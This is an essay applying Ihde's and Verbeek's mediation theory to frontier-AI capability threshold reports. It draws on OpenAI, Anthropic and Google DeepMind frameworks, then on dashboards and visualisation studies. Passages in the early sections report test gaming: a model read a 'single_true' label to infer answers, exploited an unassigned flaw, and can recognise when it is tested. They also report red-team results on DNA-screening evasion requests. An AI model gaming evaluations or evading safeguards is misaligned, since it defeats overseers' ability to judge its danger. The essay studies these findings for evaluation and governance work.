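# How capability threshold reports shape what AI evaluators notice: Ihde's and Verbeek's mediation theory applied to frontier-model risk scorecards

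## What capability threshold reports are and who reads them

A capability threshold report is a document in which an AI company states whether a model has abilities dangerous enough to call for stronger protection, and on what evidence. Before releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could cause severe harm by itself or help someone else cause it. Staff compare the results with levels of ability that the company described in advance, and the company publishes its conclusion.

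People who never saw the tests, including executives, regulators and journalists, rely on that verdict. Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek, two philosophers of technology, hold that instruments help shape what people perceive and do. A threshold report could plausibly be such an instrument, because many of its readers have no other information about the model's dangers. How much it could shape a reader's judgement depends first on what other evidence that reader has.

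METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines capability thresholds as descriptions of ability levels that would pose severe risk and require strong new protections. These thresholds are written in words, unlike test results, which are numbers. A model reaches one of the biology and chemistry thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for the gravest risks, if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

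A safeguard is any measure that makes such harm less likely once a model has the ability. Developers can train the model to refuse certain requests, run separate programs that block dangerous answers, watch how customers use the model, or guard the model's files against theft.

### From a test to a release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. One of the model's cybersecurity tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known security flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the patch that fixed the problem, and must build a working attack. An automatic grader checks how many of sixteen abilities the model demonstrates, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. The final score is an average over all 41 flaws.

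OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the long safety document released with the model, reports that Astra scored 100%. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and broke in through a different published flaw that it recalled from memory, so the score may partly have measured what Astra had read in training. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI's specialists also tried the model against well-defended browsers and operating systems, and the security firm Irregular ran outside tests.

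OpenAI then compared this evidence with its highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra met it. The company isolated its internal systems more tightly, encrypted stored copies of the model, monitored the model's activity and strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. It released the model with those safeguards in place.

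For biology, OpenAI also uses an indicative threshold, a score on a single test that staff treat as a sign that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. It is often based on expert performance. TroubleshootingBench, for example, has 156 questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Twelve scientists with doctorates took the test, and OpenAI set the indicative threshold at the 80th-percentile expert's score, 36.4%. Astra scored 48.44%, above the threshold, but someone must still judge whether good answers about failed experiments would really help a person trying to make a weapon.

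### The GPT-4o scorecard

An earlier report, OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (August 2024), shows the form at its simplest. Its scorecard assigned one of four levels to each of four categories of danger and included two rules for acting on those levels. OpenAI could deploy only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and could develop further only models that scored high or below.

| Level after safeguards | Deploy? | Develop further? | GPT-4o's categories at this level |
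|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Yes | Cybersecurity, biological threats, model autonomy |
| Medium | Yes | Yes | Persuasion (borderline) |
| High | No | Yes | None |
| Critical | No | No | None |

A reader could take in the ratings at a glance and work out that GPT-4o could be released without reading any of the evidence. Its worst rating was the highest that still allowed release. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's safety leaders, reviewed the tests and safeguards behind the ratings.

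In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) renamed the scorecard "Capabilities Reports", cut its four levels to two, High and Critical, and removed persuasion from the list of tracked categories. A model rated High could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model rated Critical could open unprecedented routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards during development as well.

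OpenAI also made a less visible change to what a level describes. The 2024 rules rated a model after safeguards, so a single rating covered both what the model could do and how well OpenAI had contained it. Since 2025 OpenAI has planned two documents, a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on whether the protections are good enough. In July 2025 the company launched ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs code for its user. It decided to treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* ties that decision to the matching safeguards. Under the 2024 rules, a rating of high after safeguards would have barred the release. OpenAI may now sell a product rated High once the safeguards are in place, which is also how a model rated Critical could reach the public in 2026.

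### Formats in use at the end of 2026

OpenAI now places its threshold report inside the system card. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a part headed "Preparedness Assessment" and then separate parts for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. The biology part has separate headings for the High tests, the Critical tests, and assessments that OpenAI labels as informational only. The card then covers safeguards. It reports on two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the verdict that both are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and that only Astra is High in self-improvement. The card keeps the short list of categories and levels from 2024 and adds many pages of evidence around it. Another revision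 may be close, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing a new version of its framework.

Anthropic has moved further from the scorecard. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy paired levels of capability with packages of required protections, called AI Safety Levels, and committed the company to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic (2026) says "quantify risk across all our deployed models". In the first, an extended argument of about a hundred pages, Anthropic set out to judge how far its whole range of models poses catastrophic risk, given both their capabilities and the safeguards that contain them. Thresholds remain part of the policy,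 and Anthropic revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. The current version is 3.4, in force since 8 July, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate provisions on what a Risk Report contains, what the company may redact and how outside review works.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, is the latest of four versions the company lists since May 2024. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process in which staff run "early-warning evaluations", then make a broader assessment that ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 added a second kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in some domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the addition but found the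 new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's internal judgement.

### Four kinds of evaluator

From here on, "evaluator" means anyone who helps produce these reports or uses them to judge a model. There are four evaluator roles, and one person can hold more than one.

Test staff run the evaluations and can read the raw transcripts, the full record of what a model wrote and did during a task. A transcript can expose a fault that doesn't show up in the score. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model received five candidate proteins and had to pick out those that would bind to a target. Only one would, but the model was not supposed to know how many there were. While analysing transcripts, OpenAI noticed that some interim versions of Astra had inferred the number from a label in the test software that included the phrase "single_true". The finding contributed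 to the company's decision to retire the test. The final Astra had scored 0.0% on it, which anyone who saw only the table would have taken for inability.

In 2026, a dispute arose over who does this work at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, the group responsible for assessing catastrophic risk, in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

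Report authors turn results, mainly scores, into a document, and they have to decide which scores to print and how. Astra declined some of the TroubleshootingBench questions, so OpenAI gave both the plain result of 48.44% and a refusal-adjusted score of 63.46%, which counts every declined question as correct. In a test on predicting how mutations change a protein's function, the released model scored 0.40 and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse dangerous requests, scored 0.35. The text has both numbers and the table has the higher one. These choices were cautious and disclosed, but later readers still see the results only after someone has made choices like these.

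The next readers are internal reviewers, who at OpenAI form the Safety Advisory Group. The group reviews the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, weighs the remaining risk and recommends a course of action, from approving the release to asking for more tests. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group also approves the threat models on which the thresholds are based, which describe how a given ability could lead to severe harm. Its members may well ask for transcripts, but under the published procedure they receive two reports written by colleagues. They are the most interesting readers for anyone who suspects that the form of a report affects judgement, because they have real influence over a release and see the evidence already sorted by category and level.

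Outside reviewers differ widely in what they can see. Some test the model themselves. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its release, in several variants, including one with the blocking programs for biology switched off and one with no biological safeguards at all. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a benchmark of requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. With the blocking programs off, earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, but the new one refused 2.1%. After SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all the requests. The variants with full production safeguards had blocked the requests throughout, so testing only the finished product would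 have missed the weakness. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. For the September model, OpenAI also included alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, a private group that studies deception in AI models.

Other outsiders have only what a company publishes. Regulators are partly in this group. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Anthropic's policy provides for formal external reviewers of its Risk Reports. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, has been able to request such a review and approve the reviewer. The general public gets an incomplete version. Anthropic redacted an entire appendix in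 the public copy of the first Risk Report under its new policy.

A patient outsider can still form an independent view from the published text. Mowshowitz went through the GPT-6.2 card part by part and doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating in biology, though he said he had little confidence in that doubt. Many readers will stop much sooner. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) condensed the full card into seven numbered points. The first gives the model's Critical rating in cybersecurity. None mentions biology, though the card devotes many pages to it and includes three new tests for Critical capability in that area.

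## Ihde and Verbeek on how instruments shape perception and action

Someone who reads "medium" beside "persuasion" on GPT-4o's scorecard forms a belief about the model from a word on a page. Ihde spent decades studying experiences of this kind, in which a person learns about one thing by looking at another. He founded postphenomenology, a school that studies experience through people's relations with particular technologies, such as spectacles, thermometers and telescopes. Verbeek extended the work from perception to action. Both use the word "mediation" for a technology's influence when it stands between a person and the world.

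### Experience and its objects

The theory begins with intentionality, a term from phenomenology, the study of experience that Edmund Husserl founded in the early twentieth century. Intentionality here means that experience is always of something, not that an action is deliberate. Verbeek (2008) explains in *Cyborg intentionality* that people always see, think about or feel something. He concludes that it makes little sense to describe people apart from their world, or the world apart from how people encounter it.

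Husserl was opposing an older picture of the mind. Ihde (2003), in *Postphenomenology*, compares that picture to a camera obscura, a dark box with a small hole through which light projects the scene outside onto the back wall. The mind sits in the box and sees only the images, so it needs some guarantee that they match the scene. Descartes relied on God for that guarantee. Ihde objects that Descartes could set up the problem only by imagining himself outside the box, where he could see both the image and the scene. If experience is directed at things from the start, the mind is not shut in a box and the problem does not arise.

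Ihde kept Husserl's idea of directedness but replaced consciousness with the living body, which looks, reaches and listens. He also placed technology inside the relation between person and world. Galileo's telescope was part of how he saw the Moon and shaped his experience of it, so an account that mentions only Galileo and the Moon is incomplete.

### The four relations

Ihde distinguished four relations by where a technology stands between a person and the world. *Tekniklerin Fenomenolojisi* (2020), a Turkish translation of a central chapter of his *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990), covers embodiment, hermeneutic and alterity relations but ends just before background relations. In the schemas below, an arrow stands for the person's directed attention and a dash for some other connection. Brackets either join two parts into one or mark parts that recede from attention.

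| Relation | Schema | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (I – technology) → world | Seeing a street through spectacles |
| Hermeneutic | I → (technology – world) | Learning from a thermometer how cold it is outside |
| Alterity | I → technology (– world) | Playing against a video game |
| Background | I (– technology – world) | Working in a room while the air conditioning hums |

People who wear spectacles look through them and soon stop noticing them. The same is true of a blind person's cane or a dentist's probe, which Brey (2000) describes as means through which people perceive and act on their surroundings. Embodiment often takes practice. A driver gradually learns to feel where the car ends and how far it is from the kerb when parking. Even then, the technology never disappears completely. Ihde imagines a suit so transparent to every sense that wearing it changes nothing, and asks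 who would buy it. People want the power a technology gives them without having to notice it, but that power comes from the change the technology makes.

In an alterity relation, a person deals with a technology as if it were another party. Ihde took the term from Emmanuel Levinas, who used it for the radical otherness of another human being, and gave it a weaker sense in which a video game, for example, is only a "quasi-other", an opponent of sorts. To show the limit, he compared a racehorse, which may refuse its rider's order to run into a wall, with a sports car, which can only fail to respond. He regarded describing computer intelligence in human terms as a sophisticated form of anthropomorphism. That judgement is harder to apply to a model that can recognise when it is being tested.

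People rarely notice background technologies. Braga (2024) describes the background relation as one in which devices create the setting for people's experiences. Few office workers think about the air conditioning until it stops, though it affects how long they can concentrate. Ihde considered such technologies no more neutral than those in the foreground.

The relations describe ways of using things, so one object can fit several of them. A video-game player, for example, handles the controller without thinking about it, reads the score on the screen and competes with the machine.

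### Reading a display

Ihde named the hermeneutic relation after hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, because people read a thermometer much as they read a text. He imagines sitting by a fire and looking out at a snowstorm. He can see that it is cold, but he cannot feel it. He learns how cold it is by looking at the pointer and numbers on a thermometer outside the window.

A practised thermometer reader can tell from the numbers that it is cold without noticing any act of interpretation. Ihde, who was used to Fahrenheit, still had to convert Celsius readings deliberately after spending plenty of time in countries that use them. He counted both experiences as hermeneutic because in each the reader sees the thermometer and not the cold itself.

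If the house has no windows, its occupant depends entirely on the thermometer and on knowing how to read it. Nuclear operators work under similar conditions, and Ihde's main example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania. The operators could not look into the reactor and knew its state only through a control panel, which gives the schema engineer → (instruments – reactor). Ihde attributed the dangerous delay partly to misread instruments. He blamed the panel's design, which did not group dials and indicators so that operators could read them quickly. Aircraft designers, by contrast, arranged the engine-speed dials in a four-engined plane so that a pilot could see at a glance which engine was out of step.

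Ihde used the word "enigma" for a fault in the relation between user, instrument and world that the user may be unable to locate. With a telescope, the fault lies between the user and the instrument, and a bad lens usually produces a visibly bad image. With a reactor's control panel, the fault can lie between the instrument and the reactor, so a perfectly legible panel can still mislead. The operator cannot tell from a clear reading whether the reactor has changed or the instrument has failed.

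One light at Three Mile Island illustrates this better than the layout of the panel. A relief valve had stuck open and was leaking cooling water. The light had gone out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed. But the designers had connected the light to the electrical signal for closing the valve, and had given the operators no direct indication of the valve's position. The light was working, and the operators read it in the obvious way. More than two hours passed before anyone shut a second valve and stopped the leak, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

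Ihde had a milder experience of the same kind on his own boat. As he approached a dock, he pulled the gear lever out of forward and then into reverse, but the boat kept moving ahead. Corrosion had broken the connection between the lever and the gearbox, so the lever's position no longer matched the gear. He discovered the fault within moments because he could see the boat moving and feel that something about the lever had changed. Ihde concludes that such a fault is easy to find when there is an independent way to check, and otherwise stays hidden. The operators at Three Mile Island did have some other evidence, since temperatures in the pipe beyond the valve were high, but they attributed this to a small leak they already knew about.

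An engineer could explain the valve light without philosophy, because the designers had measured the wrong thing. Ihde's account adds a possible reason the mistake lasted so long. A fluent reader of the panel sees "valve closed" when the panel shows only "light off", and so never examines the inference from the light to the valve. We cannot tell from the accident how much this mattered, because the operators were also poorly trained and facing more than a hundred alarms.

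### What an instrument strengthens and weakens

Ihde holds that an instrument strengthens some aspects of a thing and weakens others at the same time, which he calls amplification and reduction. Galileo's telescope revealed mountains on the Moon, but it also took the Moon out of its place in the night sky, flattened its depth and narrowed the field of view so much that he had trouble finding anything. A telephone carries a voice across a continent without the speaker's face or surroundings. Ihde also claims that the gain excites people and the loss is easy to forget. He thinks this helped drive the history of optics, since each new magnification made people curious about what a stronger one would reveal.

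The losses and gains both grow as an instrument's output looks less like its object. Ihde arranges several examples in this order, starting with tinted glasses, which slightly darken a landscape. An infrared satellite photograph of Baja California keeps the peninsula's shape but makes the vegetation stand out far more than an ordinary colour photograph would. A spectrograph spreads a star's light into coloured lines. An untrained viewer would never guess that they came from a star, but an astronomer can use them to work out its chemical composition, which its shape and brightness do not reveal. Finally, a machine can turn the lines into a list of numbers, in which the star is so hard to recognise that the astronomer has to interpret them explicitly.

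Scientists can also turn such data back into familiar-looking images. Researchers have used X-ray data from the Chandra satellite to make an image of the Crab Nebula's pulsar, the spinning remnant of an exploded star. The image could pass for a photograph, although human eyes cannot detect X-rays. Ihde says that viewers need to know the "grammar" of how such an image is made. He concludes that natural scientists are interpreters too. *Material Hermeneutics*, a review of his book *Expanding Hermeneutics*, presents this as the book's aim, against the common view that scientists reveal reality while scholars in the humanities merely interpret it.

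The idea of amplification and reduction is close to a truism on its own, because any description leaves something out. It becomes informative when someone identifies what was left out and shows that the omission affected a judgement. The loss of smells over a telephone rarely matters, but the loss of facial expressions may matter a good deal if the listener is trying to work out whether the caller is lying.

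### Several uses and settled habits

One object can also serve different purposes. Ihde describes a spinning top that people can use to fascinate a child, to play against other tops in a game, or to tell the future from its path. An engineer can develop the same device into a gyroscope, which keeps a steady direction. Ihde uses the term "multistability" for a technology's capacity to have several stable uses and meanings. The top's shape and weight still rule out most other uses.

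In *Artifacts and Attachment*, Verbeek (2005) gives the example of a revolving door. It keeps out draughts for people who can walk through it but shuts out people in wheelchairs, so its effect depends on who approaches it. Multistability therefore makes prediction difficult, because an analyst who has studied only the object does not yet know how it will affect its users.

Sedimentation helps explain why people still tend to use a familiar technology in one way. Repeated use forms habits that direct perception without deliberate thought. Ihde's ease with Fahrenheit is a simple example. The American philosopher Robert Rosenberger has applied the idea to drivers who talk on hands-free phones. He argues that long experience of phone calls has taught them to let a conversation fill their attention, so they notice less of the road even though their hands and eyes are free. Many psychologists explain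 the same distraction by the brain's limited capacity to do two things at once. Both explanations could be partly right, but if habit is the main cause, people who have rarely used a phone should be less distracted by one.

Researchers can share such habits. In the late eighteenth century, the Italian naturalist Lazzaro Spallanzani found that bats could fly safely when he covered their eyes but not when he blocked their ears. The naturalists George Montagu and Georges Cuvier ridiculed him because they believed that only sight could reveal the shapes of things. Ihde notes that the leading instruments of the period were optical and that instruments for sound came later. He does not claim that lenses caused the error, which is sensible because Montagu and Cuvier may simply have held a mistaken theory of the senses.

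### From perception to action

Verbeek goes further than Ihde's claim that an instrument changes what a person perceives. In his view, people and their world take shape together, and technology helps shape both. A driver experiences the countryside as a rapid series of sights, without its smells and sounds. The car also makes the driver someone who can live far from work and keep up with distant friends.

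Verbeek describes this by saying that subject and object "constitute each other". Read strongly, this is a claim about what people and things fundamentally are, and it is hard to see what evidence could decide it. A weaker reading, which is easier to test, is that a technology changes which features of a situation people can perceive and which roles they can take.

To explain how technology shapes action, Verbeek drew on the French scholars Bruno Latour and Madeleine Akrich, who study the role of objects in social life. They use "script" for an object's built-in instructions about how to act, like the script of a play. Latour's favourite example is the speed bump. Officials who want slower traffic could put up a sign or post a police officer, but a speed bump works with nobody there. Drivers slow down to protect their shock absorbers, whatever they think about road safety. Hotel owners similarly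 attach heavy weights to room keys so that guests will hand them in rather than carry them around.

In *What Things Do* (2005), Verbeek pairs two terms for perception, amplification and reduction, with two for action, invitation and inhibition. A speed bump inhibits fast driving. In an example he takes from Ihde, a typewriter invites a style closer to speech, whereas people who write with a pen tend to produce longer and more careful sentences. "Invites" is a metaphor meaning that the object makes one way of acting easier, more attractive or more obvious than another.

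Verbeek changed Latour's idea of a script in two ways. Latour applied it mainly to action, and Verbeek extended it to perception, since a car also affects what its driver perceives. The word "script" also suggests that a designer puts the effect in the object, whereas Verbeek locates it in the relation between the object and its user. For him, the effect matters more than whether anyone planned it. Hydraulic door closers, for example, can exclude small children and frail old people, who may be too weak to push the doors open, although the designers did not intend this.

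Culture can also change the effect. Selinger, in *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*, recalls Verbeek's thought experiment about a plastic coffee cup. The cup's script might be "throw me away" where people consider plastic worthless, but "save me" where they value it highly.

Selinger also points out that Verbeek built his theory from phenomenology and Latour's sociology and drew little on cognitive science or behavioural economics. He asks whether Verbeek accepts that human minds have universal features, such as cognitive biases, which affect behaviour beyond what social conditioning can explain. A psychologist may be able to predict how people will react to a striking number or a default option without any concept of mediation. If so, the concept has to explain something more to be useful.

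### What the instrument selects

Verbeek's other main addition concerns the hermeneutic relation. He replaces the dash between technology and world in Ihde's schema with an arrow, human → (technology → world), and calls the result composite intentionality. The person is directed at a display, and the instrument behind it is directed at particular aspects of the world. A thermometer responds to temperature, for example, and a spectrograph to frequencies of light. This does not require the instrument to have experiences, and whether a machine could have intentionality in any fuller sense is a separate dispute.

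Ihde had already described how human and mechanical selection differ. Suppose someone leaves a tape recorder at the back of a lecture hall. A student sitting there follows the lecturer and hardly hears the coughs and scraping chairs. On the recording, those noises may almost drown out the lecture. The recording makes the lecture harder to follow, but an architect trying to make the hall quieter might learn more from it than from the student.

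Verbeek takes some of his examples from art. The Dutch photographer Wouter Hooijmans photographs landscapes by starlight, leaving the shutter open for several hours. Passing animals and ripples on a lake leave no trace, so the picture contains only what stayed in place. The long exposure determines what viewers see of the landscape and gives them a view that no human eye could produce.

### The ultrasound scan

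Verbeek's discussion of ultrasound scans in pregnancy, in *Moralizing Technology* (2011), brings most of these ideas together. A probe on the woman's abdomen sends high-frequency sound into her body, and a computer builds a picture from differences in how tissues reflect it. The parents look at the picture and see their child.

The picture separates the foetus from the woman who carries it. Her body is missing or appears only as surroundings, and a foetus a few centimetres long can look as big on the screen as a newborn baby. Verbeek argues that this encourages people to think of the foetus as an individual person and of the womb as the environment in which it lives. The scan also changes the father's position, because both parents can look at the same screen, whereas before the scan the mother knew the pregnancy more closely through her own body.

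Medical staff also use the scan to take measurements, such as the thickness of the layer of fluid at the back of the foetus's neck. A thicker layer means a higher chance of Down's syndrome. This makes the foetus a possible patient. The measurement gives only a probability, so doctors may offer a further test, such as amniocentesis, which samples the fluid around the foetus. That test gives a much firmer answer but carries a small risk of miscarriage. If it confirms the condition, the parents may have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy.

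Verbeek mainly argues that the scan turns expectant parents into decision-makers. Without prenatal testing, most parents would learn about such a condition at birth. Once clinics offer the scan routinely, even parents who decline it have made a choice, and others may hold them responsible for it. The picture may strengthen the parents' attachment and make an abortion harder to contemplate, while the measurement may raise the possibility of abortion for the first time.

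The case is persuasive as a description, but it does not separate the influence of the information from the influence of the image. Parents who learn that their child has a raised chance of Down's syndrome face a new decision, and they would face it even if the result came from a blood test and they had never seen a picture. The picture's size and framing are a better candidate for mediation in a stricter sense. Researchers could test their influence by comparing parents who receive the same risk estimate with and without seeing the image. Verbeek identifies possible effects but does not measure their size.

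### Two objections

Critics within the same field have questioned the theory's foundations, and the 2024 collection *Phenomenology and the Philosophy of Technology* contains two of their challenges. In *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders*, Ritter argues that the school lacks both a clear concept of technology and a sound method.

Ihde's writing supports the complaint about the concept. He refuses to define technologies by their physical features, because that would leave out the relation between people and things. He also declines to limit the word to the products of modern science and industry, so his examples include spectacles, pianos, writing and the animal entrails that a shaman reads for signs. If anything that stands between a person and the world can count as a technology, the claim that technologies mediate experience starts to look true by definition.

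Ihde's method is open to a similar complaint. He works by variation, comparing, for instance, the Moon seen with the naked eye and the Moon seen through a telescope, and noting what changes and what stays the same. He often relies on his own experience to do this. He gives no rule for how many variations are enough, and it is unclear what observation would show that an instrument had *not* shaped someone's perception.

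Defenders of the school can answer that it inherited a different standard from pragmatism, the American philosophy that judges ideas by their practical use. Ihde says he wants a pragmatic phenomenology, and Ritter notes how much Ihde owes to the pragmatist John Dewey, who started from an organism in its environment. By this standard, a concept with unclear boundaries is acceptable if it helps people notice important differences between particular instruments.

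Ihde also has a better answer on method than his descriptions of the Moon suggest. In *Postphenomenology* he discusses the Viking raids on England. The surviving texts come mostly from monks, who were among the victims and described the Vikings as savages. Coins of Danish design and improved tools are evidence of trade and settlement as well. Each kind of evidence corrects the picture the other would give alone. By the same principle, a postphenomenologist could check a claim about an instrument against the behaviour of people who did not use it. The theory permits such comparisons but does not require them, so Ritter's criticism still partly holds. Ritter wants to revise the school, and outlines a version that returns to more of its phenomenological roots.

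The other objection is that postphenomenology is a "material idealism". Idealists hold that the mind makes the world what it is. Critics say Ihde and Verbeek give material objects a similar power and neglect how language and society help give things meaning. Romele, in *Towards a Hermeneutic Phenomenology of Technology*, argues for bringing symbolic, linguistic and social factors back in. He draws on the French philosopher Paul Ricœur, who held that all interpretation assumes some experience of meaning and that all experience involves interpretation.

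Ihde gave his critics reason for concern when he complained about "textist" colleagues who approach everything as if it were a text. In *A Prelude to Material Hermeneutics*, Ihde (2020) proposed a form of interpretation that "lets things speak" through scientific imaging, and suggested that it might often displace the interpretation of texts. With the ultrasound scan, such an approach could miss influences that do not appear in a description of the machine and its picture. A doctor who calls a result "high risk" may alarm parents more than one who gives the same result as a percentage. Religious belief and abortion law also affect what the parents think they can do.

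The school has replies to this. Ihde distinguishes the body that perceives and moves from the body that culture has shaped, and insists that people live as both at once. Verbeek's coffee cup has a different script in a different culture. Zorn (1994), in an early thesis on Ihde, divides his work into three programmes, the second of which is "cultural hermeneutics", the study of how technologies fit into whole cultures. Romele presents his proposal as an expanded version of that programme, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. It matters more in practice when the instrument consists mainly of words, because the wording may influence readers more than any physical feature.

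### Does a written rating scheme count as a technology?

Ihde would accept a written rating scheme as a technology. He treats writing as language in technological form, since it needs tools and a surface to write on, and he considers its invention more revolutionary than that of the clock or the compass. Reading also involves the body, because the reader looks down at a page as if at a miniature landscape. Unlike a map, which resembles the land it represents, a printed word does not resemble its object. A scorecard on a page or screen therefore fits the hermeneutic relation, while an unwritten scheme in someone's head does not.

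A scorecard's link to the model is more complicated than a thermometer's link to temperature. Mercury expands when it gets warmer, but a model's cybersecurity rating depends on the tests that staff chose, the results they selected and a committee's judgement. Ihde allows for hermeneutic relations without a physical link, and his examples include casting bones to diagnose an illness. He thinks a shaman using this method would probably miss appendicitis but might detect a conflict in the community that a Western doctor would overlook. Calling a scorecard a technology in Ihde's sense therefore doesn't imply that it is accurate, but it does suggest where to look for errors. They can enter wherever someone makes a choice in producing the scorecard.

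A scorecard is a weaker example of how Verbeek thinks objects affect action. He stresses that a speed bump works through its physical presence and that a road sign, if it slows drivers at all, does so quite differently. OpenAI's 2024 rule that it could deploy only models rated medium or below resembles the sign. People follow such a rule because the company has adopted it, and they would have the same reason to follow it if they had heard it in a meeting. Software that blocked a release without an acceptable rating would be closer to the speed bump. An ordinary scorecard plausibly has a narrower influence of its own, on what readers notice first, what they compare and what they never think to ask about.

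## Scores and dashboards as instruments, and how to test their influence

Researchers have studied a map of academics, government dashboards and a severity score for software flaws, all of which, like a scorecard, present data people have already collected and sorted. Some applied Ihde's and Verbeek's theory directly, and others reached similar views from different starting points. Their work suggests how a threshold report might affect its readers, but it includes few measurements of such effects.

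### A map that its readers helped to change

In *The Hermeneutic Circle of Data Visualization*, Rodighiero and Romele discuss the Affinity Map, a network diagram that Rodighiero designed as a doctoral project. It covers about a thousand scholars in one school of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. Each laboratory is a circle with its members inside, and the map shows who teaches, supervises or publishes together. It also uses the vocabulary of the laboratories' papers to suggest which laboratories might have reason to collaborate.

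The project began as a tool for the school's managers. In its second year, scholars at an annual assembly asked to use the map too. Rodighiero kept the same data but redesigned the display to discourage people from ranking one another. The new version left out all counts of publications and citations, and instead used arcs of varying thickness to show each person's teaching, supervision and publications relative to laboratory colleagues.

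In 2016, the school laid the map out on 250 square metres of floor. Scholars looked down from the balconies, then walked across it to find their laboratory and themselves. Many asked why their publication arc was empty, and the usual cause was a faulty record in the university's database. They could change how they appeared in later versions by uploading the missing papers.

Rodighiero and Romele call this cycle "iterativity", by which they mean that designers and readers revise a display in turn. They add "collectivity", because many people supply the data, read the map together and find themselves on it. Ihde's schemas include neither, since each depicts one person using one technology on one occasion.

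The map clearly led some people to correct their records, but Rodighiero and Romele say it is too early to tell whether it changed how anyone did research. Even with the figures removed, some scholars still felt assessed, especially those seeking permanent posts. The designers eventually made a public version without names.

Threshold reports go through a similar cycle. OpenAI, for example, supplied an updated variant of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio reported its early findings. Company staff also find themselves in these reports, because a rating of their model is partly a judgement on their work. But while a scholar who uploaded a missing paper made the map more accurate, a company that trains a model to pass a particular test may improve the result without removing the danger.

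### Dashboards, used and unused

Dashboards bring several charts, numbers or gauges together on one screen. In *What is a Dashboard*, the media theorist Nathaniel Tkacz (2023) reduces them to three elements: a display, data and a function in helping someone think. The display must also change as new data arrive, so he does not count a poster as a dashboard. By this definition, a published threshold report is closer to a poster, and his findings apply to it only loosely.

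Tkacz's book *Being with Data* treats the dashboard as a format, or a way of arranging things. Kempeneer's review of the book traces the dashboard from the board that shielded a carriage driver from mud, through car instruments, to the screens that managers use to "drive" a company. In one case study, a British hospital's software supplier promised displays that match the way people think. Tkacz replies that the displays encourage people to think in certain ways. In another, staff in a Brazilian situation room make decisions from a large screen whose data only need to be useful for the moment. A threshold report has to stay useful for longer, since a regulator may rely on it months after the release. According to Kempeneer, Tkacz builds on Latour and on theories of cognition, so he reaches a position close to Verbeek's in a different way.

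*Governance by Dashboard* (Bartlett and Tkacz, 2017), a study of dashboards in British government, describes one for the European Health Insurance Card, which entitled British travellers to medical care abroad. The dashboard showed 2.09 million transactions a year at £1.19 each, with 95.2% of users applying online. A manager could tell from these figures that the service was cheap and mostly digital, but not whether a sick traveller had received treatment. Bartlett and Tkacz warn that organisations may come to favour data they can capture regularly over data that matter more but are harder to display. They describe this as a tendency and do not measure how often it happens.

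Their fieldwork also gives reason for caution about how much displays influence their users. At a government department, staff switched on the large screen by the entrance only when the researcher arrived. One group of users worked so closely with the underlying data that they had no use for the dashboard. Test staff who have read a model's transcripts may likewise have little use for the finished threshold report. Tkacz says that how far a dashboard shapes its users "can only be determined empirically".

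### From single users to groups

Committees read threshold reports, and a theory about individual users may miss what happens when people read together. Dameski, Spahn and colleagues (2024) argue in *System-Phenomenology* that postphenomenologists have studied individuals and, more recently, whole societies, but have neglected crowds and small groups. They propose a "mediation triangle" of individuals, collectives and objects, in which technology influences the relation between each pair.

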